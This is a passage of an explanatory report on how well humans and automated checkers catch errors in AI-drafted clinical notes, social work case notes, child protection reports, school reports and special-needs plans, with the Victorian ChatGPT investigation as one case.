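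The experiment had no group that saw the paper without a report, so some of the difference in marks may come from the 7% score raising them rather than the 87% score lowering them. It used one paper and two extreme scores, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used an AI detector or an AI plagiarism checker. The effect could be smaller for a score of 40% or for teachers who have seen detectors fail. Du and colleagues cite research in which some detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers at especially high rates, so for those students the score may itself be a false claim about a named person.

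Unlike the teachers' number, which was about who had written a text, a confidence indicator is about whether the text is true. The risk for reviewers would probably be the opposite, since a label such as "96% reliable" at the top of Leo's draft could lead the nurse to read everything below it less critically, including the exclusion. Marks on individual sentences might avoid some of this effect, but the red sentences show that such marks can also strengthen an overall impression. Software could let the nurse read the draft once before showing any score, though none of these experiments tested that.

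### How well a second model checks what is there

Automated checkers are attractive because they are fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one that scored each summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took around ten minutes. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores.

VeriFact has been tested in more detail. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final test set of 13,070 statements, drawn from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each stay had one summary written by doctors and another written by an AI model. Three clinicians checked every statement against the patient's record and labelled it, and the majority label was treated as correct. Additional clinicians settled cases in which all three disagreed. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical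 Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' judgment on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. According to Fox and colleagues, the 93.2% is for VeriFact's best configuration and has a 95% confidence interval of 92.3% to 94.0%.

These figures do not show that VeriFact is five percentage points better than a clinician. In the study's 2025 version, the 88.5% was for short statements that each contained a single fact, and VeriFact scored 88.8% on those. Its best score in that version, 92.7%, was for whole sentences, on which the clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. A majority label is also easier to match than one colleague's opinion because it is less affected by individual quirks.

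The 93.2% agreement figure does not measure the share of false claims that the checker catches. VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 statements about the man with the breathing tube as supported. If those labels were right, a checker that approved every statement would have been correct on 90% of them and caught none of the errors.

Clinicians also often disagreed about which statements the record failed to support. When at least one of the three chose "not supported", agreement was about a third. Selecting statements with at least one objection automatically lowers that figure, but the answer key is still least certain for the statements a reviewer most needs to find.

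VeriFact compares a text with the patient's existing record, which suits summaries of that record. A scribe's draft consists largely of what people said that day, most of which isn't in the record yet, so a similar checker for scribes would need the transcript. Chung and colleagues found lower agreement on summaries written by doctors, who had access to information missing from the test records. They warn that performance could also fall when a reviewer adds new information to an AI draft.

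VeriFact also treats the record as true. If an AI tool summarised the file of the London man with the false diabetes diagnosis, VeriFact could find the earlier entry and label the diabetes "supported". An evidence link would have the same weakness unless it led to the original hospital letter, where the reviewer could see that the patient had tonsillitis.

### Why a mark cannot show what is missing

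Confidence indicators and evidence links can only mark text that is in the draft, so they cannot flag an omission. The draft doesn't mention Leo's peanut allergy, so there is no word probability to display, no sentence to hedge, and no statement to link to evidence. VeriFact checks the statements a text contains and does not look for omissions. A draft with a green mark beside every sentence could even look more complete than it is.

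A second model that has the transcript could in principle notice the gap by comparing the draft with what the mother said. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the Fox audit, tested whether AI judges do this. The researchers checked and repaired notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact in each. They used transcripts rather than clinician-written notes as the standard because all 98 of the clinician-written notes they checked differed from the conversation in at least one way that mattered.

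Eight versions of an AI judge each read the transcript and scored the flawed and correct copies separately. They gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Each tie counted as half, and guessing would achieve 50%.

A reviewer in a clinic has only one copy of each note. When the best version judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The same version found 51.3% of the errors in a separate set of medical texts labelled by physicians, with false alarms on 10% of the correct texts. The tasks differ because those texts had no transcript, but the gap in detection rates is large.

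Asking the judge to look for omissions helped only a little. The team's working judge had been told that omissions were not errors. Replacing that instruction with one to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes it flagged from 16.4% to 25.6%, while the share of complete notes it flagged stayed at 12.1%. The researchers' explanation is that the model can compare an added sentence with the transcript, but the question "Is anything missing?" gives it no particular text to examine.

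They instead had one model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another check whether the note contained each fact. For Leo, the question would become "Does the note record a peanut allergy?", which has a definite answer. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and only 2.7% of the complete ones. It also named the missing fact, so a reviewer could check the flag quickly. A single prompt that followed the same steps and let the model reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of models agreed well with physicians on whether facts were present in clinical summaries.

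The list has to be selective. A simpler version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because a good note leaves out much of what people say. Both better methods also performed poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. An allergy mentioned only under "History" could pass the check, even though the next doctor would look under "Allergies".

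Even the better detection rate leaves most omissions unmarked. Doctors in the Davis pilot reported omissions in 18% of their drafts. If that rate holds in a set of 100 drafts and the single prompt performs as it did in the test, the prompt would flag about 7 of the 18 drafts with omissions, along with 5 complete ones. Of the 88 unflagged drafts, 11 would still have an omission. The absence of a flag would therefore lower the risk only from 18% to about 13%, so the nurse would still need to recall whether the mother had said anything that the draft left out.

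The rates might also change in use. When the researchers ran the judges on notes from real scribes, the cut-off scores set on the test notes no longer gave the same results. They had to recalibrate the single prompt on the new notes, and a clinic might have to do the same for its own scribe. The choice of judge model also affects the rates. With a judge from a different model family, one of the original designs flagged about 20% of notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate under 4%, although it was still much better at finding added and altered facts.

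A template can provide some of the same help without a second model. If every school health note has an "Allergies" heading, the nurse can notice when the space beneath it is empty. This works only for facts that the designers expected, and only if the software leaves the space empty when it has no answer. It may instead invent one, like the aspirin allergy in the Fox audit.

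## Case notes and court reports in social work

Much of what a social worker records has no set place on a form and no test to confirm it, unlike an allergy in a medical record. A case note may describe how frightened a child seemed, or how a widower copes with cooking. Councils use these notes to decide who gets care and whether to ask a court to remove a child from home. Adults who grew up in care may later read them to learn about their childhoods.

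AI scribes have spread quickly through social work. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research organisation, as finding that 85 local authorities use them in social care. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?* that more than 40 English councils had piloted one prominent product, Magic Notes. Magic Notes fits each note to a template the social worker chooses.

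### What social workers found in their drafts

The institute's study of these tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, came out in February 2026. Its researchers worked across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British social enterprise. They conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools with adults or children. The others were with senior managers who buy or evaluate the tools, and with experts from industry and universities.

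In the most serious error, a social worker's draft indicated suicidal ideation, although the client had never mentioned it. The worker, quoted in Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, removed the claim but said it could have had consequences "further on down the road" if it had reached the case note. CARE writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records.

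Other errors got through. One interviewee said a child's file contained wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Another worker said the transcripts often included "gibberish".

*What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar transcript from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, adds examples from Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers. In one, a document mentioned things like the weather or pets when the worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Such a note would mislead the next reader about the child's life at home even if everything in it were true. Another worker called the way a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

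What Magic Notes includes depends partly on the template. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the same webinar that it includes the weather and the football if he picks the general meeting template, but leaves them out if he picks the formal supervision one. A stricter template would have kept the cat out of the child's file, but it could also leave out a casual remark that later turns out to matter.

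The interviews show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. A social worker who records 200 conversations a year might tell an interviewer about one bad draft. That may have been the only bad draft that year, or the only one of 20 that the worker noticed. People are also more likely to remember an invented suicide risk than a wrong date. Councils can't supply the error rate either, because each evaluates its own tool and, according to Bruff, most concentrate on efficiency rather than the quality of the records.

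### Two minutes or an hour

The councils made social workers responsible for checking and correcting the drafts, and the workers accepted this as a professional duty. But there was little agreement about what a check should involve. Some workers told the researchers that they spent two minutes skimming for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system, while others went through it line by line. CASCAIDr reports that some spent an hour checking a draft, while colleagues who were short of time skimmed and pasted.

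These habits would produce very different records. In the search model from the first section, a two-minute check catches about a third of the errors, and an hour would catch practically all of them. The model's timing is an assumption, and rereading won't find an error that the worker has no way to recognise. Still, "a social worker has checked this note" could mean almost anything between those two results.

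None of the interviewees thought AI errors were getting into their own records, because they were confident of catching them. But some were worried about errors they had seen in the records of colleagues, who may well feel just as confident. The doctors in Biro's experiment missed most of the errors in the AI drafts and then rated the drafts as trustworthy. A social worker who misses an invented remark gets no more feedback than those doctors did.

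How well a worker can check a note also depends on the recording. Bruff said that recordings made in hospitals, or in large families where people shout over one another, tend to produce poor output. When someone does not want a recorder in the room, some workers dictate their notes in the car after the visit. This respects the person's wishes, but the recording then shows only what the worker remembered, so it can't settle a dispute about what the family said.

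The recording will often be gone by the time anyone disputes the note. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Dumfries and Galloway has its supplier delete transcripts after 90 days at most. Lefley gives the example of a council that relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts to justify taking a child into care. If the parent replies "I didn't say that", a court without the audio has little to go on besides the note and the memories of the parent and the social worker. Lefley adds that the missing audio could also help a parent who did say it and now denies it.

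Some councils in the study banned AI tools from statutory work (the formal processes required by law), while others wanted to use them wherever they could. Some police forces doubted the tools' accuracy and banned them from meetings between officers, social workers and children. A social worker may therefore have to switch between an AI draft and a notepad several times in one case.

If an error harms someone, the worker who approved the note is the most exposed. The institute warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for mistakes that began in the software, and called for guidance that makes clear who is accountable. Bruff noted that nobody has settled how to divide the blame among the worker, the council and the company that made the model. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, has started to look at the question. *Understanding the emerging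 use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* presents research the regulator commissioned in 2025, partly to find out what AI means for its professional standards.

### What happens to the time saved

Most interviewees valued the tools, often greatly. Meers and colleagues cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on tasks such as writing notes, emails and reports, and this burden drives people out of the profession. Some interviewees said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. One had stopped turning on the laptop at night and at weekends. Several said they could listen properly because they no longer had to type during visits. A worker in children's services used the extra time to ask children about their day at school, instead of covering only what the law required.

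Some of these benefits could make records more accurate. A worker who is looking at the child may notice more, and the interviewees said the tools captured details they might otherwise have forgotten. Notes written late at night from memory also contain errors, and the study did not compare them with records made using the tools.

Dumfries and Galloway Council found that its children and families staff were working nine hours a week beyond their paid time, and that administration took up about a third of their time. It then tried Magic Notes in an adult protection team with many vacancies. Morgan said that staff reports and data showed average savings of up to nine hours a week.

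That figure comes from a council that chose the tool and likes it. The council has trained 1,100 staff, but only about 300 people use the tool regularly, and those who gain most from a tool are the most likely to keep using it. Morgan also acknowledges that correcting a draft may sometimes take a worker as long as writing the note from scratch, and considers this acceptable.

Morgan said the council did not intend to use the time saved to give social workers more cases. But one manager elsewhere wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two, and others felt pressure to show a return on the money spent. One worker said team discussions were about how people used the tool and how much time it had saved them, rather than quality.

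Suppose a note takes an hour to write by hand, and an AI draft takes 20 minutes to check properly. The tool then saves 40 minutes. If the council counts the whole hour as saved and fills it with another visit, the worker has to do the check in the evening or cut it short. The pathology experiment described earlier suggests people rely more on a machine's answer when they are short of time.

An evaluation that measures only time would make this worse, because it would count the worker who reads for two minutes as the tool's greatest success and the one who checks every line, and saves no time, as a failure. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article with the same title as the institute's study, that employers should set aside some of the saved time for review. Councils could do this by deciding how long a check should take before they work out how many extra visits the tool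 makes possible. But they would be guessing at the right length unless they also measured errors.

### How carers judged checked and unchecked notes

Meers and colleagues tested how much the check matters to the people the notes affect. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and excluded 25 who failed an attention test. About half of the remaining 1,102 cared for someone who had been through a social care needs assessment, and a tenth had been through one themselves.

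All the carers read about Alex, who has mobility problems and meets a social worker at home for an hour to discuss what support to provide. Alex becomes tearful during the meeting. The researchers randomly assigned each carer to one of three versions. In the first, the social worker types notes on a laptop and reviews them afterwards. In the second, software records the meeting and summarises it, and the social worker reviews the summary and corrects it where necessary. In the third, the social worker downloads the software's summary without checking it against the recording. In every version, the social worker then uses the notes or summary to decide what Alex needs.

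The carers rated nine statements about the fairness of the process on a scale where 3 was neutral and 5 was most favourable. The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed Alex to express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
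| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |

The carers rated the checked AI summary about as highly as typed notes on six of the nine statements, including four of those in the table. They rated it lower on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. The unchecked summary scored worse than the checked one on everything except collecting only necessary information.

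People evidently care whether a human checks the summary. But the experiment had no version where the social worker used typed notes without reviewing them, so some of the anger at the third version may be about carelessness in general rather than AI. The sample also came from an online panel and does not represent all carers.

The larger problem with the experiment is that the carers knew exactly what the social worker had done, which real families do not. A worker who skims a draft for two minutes and pastes it into the file falls somewhere between the second and third versions, as does one who reads the draft carefully but never opens the recording. The experiment shows how much people trust a promise to check, but a council could gain that trust even if its staff had no time to do the checking.

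In almost 46,000 words of comments, many of the carers also said they wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. This could be an effective safeguard, because that person was at the meeting and knows facts that the professional can only recall or look up. Leo Marsh's mother would have seen at once that he had not missed fifty days of school. She might also have disputed things that were true, so the nurse would still have had to decide what the record should contain. Someone in crisis or with a cognitive impairment may not be able to check a summary.

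### Milder descriptions of women

Neither the social worker nor the person described is likely to notice an error that appears only when somebody compares many records. The first section described an experiment in which Google's Gemma model summarised the same care notes under a man's name and a woman's. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (London School of Economics, August 2025) reports that, overall, Gemma's summaries played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in the summaries about men.

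Councils decide how much help people get based partly on how severe their needs appear, so milder wording could lead to less care for women. That effect on care is an inference, because the study compared summaries rather than decisions. The result also comes from one model, and a council's scribe may use a different one.

The summaries of Mr and Mrs Jones quoted in the first section could each be true, so a check for false specific claims would pass both. The bias is in which of two defensible descriptions the software produces, and a social worker sees only that one.

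Reading more records would help only if there were hundreds of them. Suppose a tool uses the word "unable" in 30% of its summaries about men and 20% of those about women with the same needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a social worker would have to compare nearly 300 summaries about men with the same number about women, far more than anyone could keep in mind. Even a clear gap in real files might reflect different needs among the men and women a council supports, rather than bias in the tool.

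The LSE method avoids this problem because only the person's gender changes. A council could test its own tool the same way by swapping the names and pronouns in a few hundred old notes and summarising both versions several times, since these models rarely write the same text twice. It could then count how often the strong words appear in each set of summaries. This is a job for the council or the supplier, because checking individual drafts, however carefully, cannot replace it.

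Newer or larger models may not solve the problem. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested openly available models on life-story interviews and found that their summaries differed by race and gender, emphasising work for Black women and leisure for white women, for example. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and sometimes seemed to add more bias when the task called for interpretation. The models also underemphasised emotionally weighty events, much like the note about pets and weather in a home where the parents were fighting.

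### A child protection report in Victoria

The best-documented AI error in social work occurred in the Australian state of Victoria and involved ChatGPT rather than an AI scribe. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which oversees privacy in the state's public bodies, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

In about September 2023, a child protection worker wrote a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences. The charges did not concern the child, but the court had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders. The report was meant to help the court decide on longer-term arrangements.

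The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later presented the doll as a strength of the family, because it showed that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" and supported the child's development. It also called the parents' behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited them with care and support.

Unlike the invented suicidal thoughts, the doll was real, and the worker's information about it was apparently correct, but the report gave it a false meaning. A second model that checked each statement against the file might therefore have passed the sentence about toys. A human reader could see the problem from the earlier passage in the same document, without a recording or outside source.

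At least two people had the chance to notice the errors before the report went to court. The worker told the department that they had checked ChatGPT's text and changed it to make sure it was relevant and made sense. The team manager then reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after it went to court, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's legal representatives read it and became suspicious of the odd language and weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, and told the family and OVIC what had happened. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

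Unlike the manager, the lawyer had not worked on the draft and was about to rely on it in front of a judge, so they were better placed to spot problems. The report also showed signs of AI use in its American spellings, nonsensical sentences and glowing descriptions that child protection staff would not normally use.

Reviewers may not get such clues from newer tools. Dumfries and Galloway gave its supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to imitate, and Morgan said that the tool adapts to a worker's own style as they edit. That should make the notes read better, but the council relies on managers to check that records do not look AI-written, and a false claim in the house style would pass that check. To find substantive errors, managers would have to compare some notes with the transcripts before the supplier deletes the transcripts.

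### How far the use of ChatGPT had spread

The worker admitted using ChatGPT for about a month, including for case notes, letters and two court reports, to save time and make the work look more professional. Colleagues said this had been well known in the team for three or four months, possibly longer. The department then reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in documents from 100 of them (12.6%).

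The figure of 100 is only a rough guide, because the department already had concerns about the quality of the unit's work and its reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a strange passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice. One paragraph they flagged described a filthy family home in great detail, including empty pizza boxes, a musty smell and mildew on the bathroom walls. A worker could have seen all of that, or ChatGPT could have added it to a brief note about an untidy house. The reviewers could also easily have missed plainer AI text. They judged that no other document damaged the assessment of risk as much as the report about the doll, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples.

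A record of the prompts and answers would have settled many of these questions, but ChatGPT stored them in each user's own account, where the department could not see them. The department's logs showed only that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department emailed those employees to ask what they had used ChatGPT for, and ten replied.

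The worker denied entering names or other identifying details. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, partly because someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove every name and then put it back. The family's information had therefore gone to OpenAI, outside the department's control, so the case involved a privacy breach as well as a problem of accuracy.

### What the commissioner ordered

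OVIC held the department responsible, not only the worker. When the worker wrote the report, the department had general policies on technology and privacy but no specific rules on generative AI, and it had run sessions on the risks only for managers and leaders. It issued guidance in October 2023 and held two staff sessions on AI that mostly covered phishing and hackers. OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

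On 3 September 2024 it therefore issued a compliance notice; disobeying the notice is a criminal offence. The department had to tell child protection staff not to use such AI text tools for official work. By 5 November 2024 it had to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Microsoft 365 Copilot, and start scanning for new ones to block. It had to keep these measures in place for two years and report every six months on how well they were working.

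This ban is much stricter than the British approach, which lets social workers use the tools and relies on them to check the results. It removes the risk that a reviewer will miss an AI error, provided that staff don't use AI tools on their own phones. It also removes the benefits that British social workers described. The department could apply to OVIC to lift parts of the ban if the technology or the department's controls improved, but it would need very strong evidence.

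The department accepted that it had breached the state's privacy principles and promised to carry out the orders. It also called the case an isolated incident and wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found staff doing this.

The notice required the department to block the tools until 5 November 2026, but set no end date for the instruction to staff not to use them. As of August 2026, OVIC had not updated its page on the investigation since September 2024, so the public record does not show how well the blocks worked or whether the department asked to have them lifted.

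## School reports and plans for pupils with special needs

Victoria banned AI text tools from child protection work, but many schools in England have no rule on whether teachers may use them to write about pupils. Wespieser (2026), in *From novelty to normal*, reports on surveys that Teacher Tapp, a polling app for teachers, ran in November and December 2025. Of the teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 39% had used it for school reports. Since 12% of teachers had never used AI for schoolwork, about 34% of all teachers had used it for reports. Among AI users in primary schools, the figure was 55%. Wespieser describes the task only as "school reports", which could mean anything from fixing a sentence to drafting the whole text.

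In June 2025, Teacher Tapp asked primary teachers about their school's policy on using AI to write reports. *The rise of 'AI enabled' teachers* reports that 53% said their school had no clear policy. *Can you use AI to write reports?* reports that 33% said their school explicitly allowed it and 5% said their school banned it. Only 13% said there were any rules for its use. Some schools may have rules that teachers don't know about, and which therefore don't affect how they check reports, because 27% of headteachers said their school allowed AI with specific rules, compared with 11% of classroom teachers.

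Many schools also lack a general AI policy. In a February 2026 survey for the National Education Union's *State of education*, 49% of teachers in English state schools said their school had no AI policy for staff or students, although 76% used AI tools for their work. In Wales, the inspectorate Estyn visited 21 schools chosen for their use of AI, and its report *New Era* (2025) found that very few schools had a separate AI policy.

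### A report written from one mark and two notes

Estyn describes how teachers in several Welsh schools write reports with AI. They enter key phrases or bullet points, the tool turns these into a narrative, and the teacher edits the result. An invented example shows what can happen when the notes are thin. Sam Marsh, Leo's older brother, is in Year 9. His science teacher enters "62%", "good practical work" and "homework late twice". The tool returns this:

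> Sam scored 62% in his end-of-year exam, an improvement on last year. His practical work is good, and he follows safety instructions carefully. He often hands in homework late, which has held back his progress. Sam works well with his classmates. To improve, he should revise chemical equations.

| Claim in the draft | What the teacher entered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sam scored 62% | "62%" | Supported |
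| The mark was for an end-of-year exam | A mark, with no test named | Stretched |
| It was an improvement on last year | Nothing | Invented |
| His practical work is good | "Good practical work" | Supported |
| He follows safety instructions carefully | Nothing about safety | Invented |
| He often hands in homework late | "Homework late twice" | Stretched |
| Late homework has held back his progress | Nothing about its effect | Invented |
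| He works well with his classmates | Nothing | Invented |
| He needs to revise chemical equations | Nothing | Invented |

The notes fully support only two of the nine claims. Five are hallucinations, though some may happen to be true. A teacher who compares the draft with the notes can see which claims the tool added. Deciding whether those claims are true is harder, because nobody recorded a year of science lessons. The teacher could check the claims about the exam, last year's mark and the homework against a markbook, but would probably have to rely on memory for those about Sam's behaviour in the laboratory and with his classmates.

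False claims that are pleasant may be the hardest to catch, because nobody has much reason to question them. If a report says a pupil "works well with his classmates" when they have been leaving him out all year, it will mislead his next teacher about something they need to know.

Teachers remember less about each pupil when they have more of them. A secondary teacher with ten classes of 28 has 280 pupils, and may see each of them for only an hour or two a week. If every draft contained five invented claims, that teacher would have to check 1,400 of them. A primary teacher with one class of 30 would have to check 150, all about children they teach every day.

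*Leveraging Large Language Models for Actionable Course Evaluation Student Feedback to Lecturers* (2024) describes a similar problem at a university, where a model turned students' comments into advice for lecturers. The model wrote about the same amount however many comments it received. On the seven courses where only one student had responded, the output included feedback that the student had not given. Most of the additions seemed to come from the step that asked for actionable feedback, rather than from the summary before it. The equivalent in Sam's report is the sentence about chemical equations, so teachers might do better to write the "next steps" themselves.

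### Whether the saved time could pay for checking

Primary teachers spend more than 15 hours on average writing end-of-year reports, and secondary teachers spend less than five, according to Teacher Tapp's *The 2024–25 School Report Is In* (2025). For a class of 30, 15 hours is half an hour per child. A secondary teacher who wrote about 280 pupils in five hours would have about a minute for each.

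Hack and Dinsey (2025), in *MyReports*, describe a school system's in-house AI tool that turns teachers' notes into prose and corrects spelling and grammar. In two years it produced tens of thousands of reports and, by the school system's estimate, cut writing time by up to 40%. A 40% cut would save the primary teacher six hours, or 12 minutes per child.

The search model from the first section, in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, gives a rough idea of what a reviewer could find in those 12 minutes.

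| Minutes of checking per report | Errors caught | Hours saved for a class of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5 |
| 6 | 70% | 3 |
| 12 | 91% | 0 |

These detection rates are optimistic for claims that the teacher can't remember well enough to judge. The 40% is also a maximum, and may already allow for some checking. Still, a primary school could require teachers to spend several minutes checking each report and leave them with less work overall. Secondary schools have little time to save, so a proper check could easily take longer than writing the comment by hand.

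A teacher writing in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, dictates each report to ChatGPT in two or three minutes and estimates that a class of 30 would in theory take an hour and a half. That is three minutes per pupil, which leaves at most one minute for reading the draft. But two or three minutes of speech contain far more about a pupil than a mark and two notes, so the tool has fewer gaps to fill with invented details. The teacher also sets aside part of a lesson for pupils to read their reports. If they did this before the reports went home, they could correct mistakes.

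Hack and Dinsey rely on a human in the loop for accuracy and also mention monitoring to safeguard quality. Their summary of the project reports strong gains in quality but no error rate. At the British School in Tokyo, ten secondary teachers volunteered to try AI for report writing and gave feedback. In *Supporting not replacing*, Murtaza calls the trials successful and says that the following term the school extended the tools to all staff who write reports. Volunteers' feedback can show whether a tool is convenient, but Biro's experiment showed that users' approval is a poor test of accuracy.

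### How often teachers change what AI writes

The best evidence on how teachers edit AI drafts comes from a study of feedback on pupils' answers. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 drafts from a platform used in Brazilian schools and universities. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Fifty-seven teachers never edited any, while the tenth who edited most often changed about two thirds or more of theirs.

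By comparison, the Davis doctors left only 14.9% of their notes unedited. But the teachers had an easier job, because their drafts averaged 43 words, the student's answer was on the screen, and the teacher had marked that answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the tool wrote anything. Many of the unedited drafts may have needed no change, and some of the teachers who never edited may have seen only a few drafts.

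When teachers did edit, they usually shortened the text, from 48 words to 41 on average, and often replaced explanations with simpler corrections. As with the doctors, many edits were about style or usefulness rather than truth. If teachers treat pupil reports the same way, most of the fabricated sentences in them will reach parents. This is far from certain, because teachers may take more care over a report that goes to the family.

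### Plans for children with special needs in England

An Education, Health and Care Plan (EHC plan) has many more legal consequences than a report on a pupil's year. In England, it is the legal document that sets out a child's special needs and the support the council must provide. Council officers write it from reports by psychologists, doctors, schools and parents, so unlike Sam's teacher, they have documents to check the draft against.

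Plans have contained serious errors even when no one reported using AI. Dickens, in *Wrong names and rule-breaking*, quotes a school leader who had seen plans copied from another child's, with the wrong name still in them. The same phrase appeared 40 times in ten plans from Milton Keynes. Inspectors in Hertfordshire found that errors remained in final plans after parents had pointed them out in drafts. Consultants who reviewed nearly 400 plans found that more than 90% did not comply with the official code of practice, many because they were too vague. A vague plan can fail a child even if it contains no false claims, for example by offering "1:1 or small group support" without giving the hours.

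Two investigations by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about English councils, show other ways a record can go wrong. In *London Borough of Ealing (24 010 964)* (2025), the council based a child's draft plan on an outdated version. The draft left out recent information from a consultant about the child's epilepsy. The mother noticed, and the council sent a corrected draft about two months later. *Council wrote to 99 families about EHC Plan reviews* (2025) reports that the council in Stockton-on-Tees told 99 families it had reviewed their children's plans when it had not. One letter gave a Saturday as the date of the supposed review.

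Neither decision mentions AI, but both suggest limits on what an AI tool could fix. A tool that writes only from the documents it receives would also omit the epilepsy if an officer gave it the old file. If it summarised a file containing one of the Stockton letters, it would probably record the review as done. In either case, an officer who checked the draft against the same file would find no mismatch. The family knows the child and would notice the error, and councils that amend a plan must give parents at least 15 days to comment on the draft. However, the Hertfordshire inspection shows that councils do not always act on what parents tell them.

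Councils have a strong reason to speed up drafting. In Somerset, families waited an average of 32 weeks for an assessment and final plan, against a legal limit of 20. Somerset Council's factsheet *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes*, last updated in October 2025, describes a "Digital Assistant" that arranges information from professionals and families into a first draft. Officers review, edit and approve every draft before the family sees it. The council promised plans "of a reliable quality, every time", although it was still testing the tool and had not put it into use. By May 2026, its page *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool* stated that the assistant had undergone "extensive testing". Neither document gives the number of drafts tested, the errors found or the share that officers caught.

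A commercial tool has reached many more children. Agilisys (2026), which sells it, counts 6,939 uses in 25 local authorities between September 2025 and July 2026. It describes every draft as "checked, refined and approved" by a user, but publishes no figures for how much users changed or how often the drafts were wrong. The company says the next version should "handle complex cases more reliably", which suggests that the current one has had some trouble with them. Plans for children with complex needs also draw on the most documents, so their drafts probably take longest to check.

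de Coverley and Hirschmann (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans*, a note by two barristers, cite the company's claim that the tool saves more than six hours per plan. If that is right, an officer could spend two hours tracing each statement to its source and still save four. They also point out that AI can already add evidence links to the support listed in a plan, which would make this much quicker. The barristers think court challenges are inevitable if councils use AI to write plans without adequate human oversight.

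An earlier government-funded project involving three councils in 2018–19 estimated that analytics and AI could save around 25% of the cost or time of producing plans. Its headline result, like those for the newer tools, was about efficiency.

### Individualized education programs in the United States

American schools write a similar document called an individualized education program (IEP). Federal law requires one for each of more than 8 million pupils with disabilities. It describes how the pupil is doing, sets goals for the year and lists the support the school will provide.

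The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit research group, surveyed 806 teachers in the summer of 2025, including 275 in special education. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that 57% of the special education teachers had used AI to help with individualized education programs (IEPs) or similar plans in the previous school year, up from 39% a year earlier. The share who used it to write plans in full rose from 8% to 15%. Ariana Aboulafia, the survey report's lead author, is most worried about this 15%, according to NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026). Some of these teachers may have checked the finished plans carefully, so the 15% does not measure how many plans went unreviewed. But only 22% of all the teachers surveyed had received any training or guidance on risks such as inaccuracy.

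Research on the quality of these plans is fairly encouraging, but it does not measure whether the plans are factually accurate. In one study that Blad describes, experienced special educators found no statistically significant difference in quality between goals written by teachers alone and goals written with ChatGPT. In another, teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT wrote better-rated goals than a control group. The raters looked at qualities such as whether other teachers could use the goals. Suppose a goal is for a girl to read 90 words a minute by June. A rater might score it highly because it is clear and measurable. But if the plan gives her current speed as 70 when it is really 40, the goal is probably out of reach, and the rater would have no way to know.

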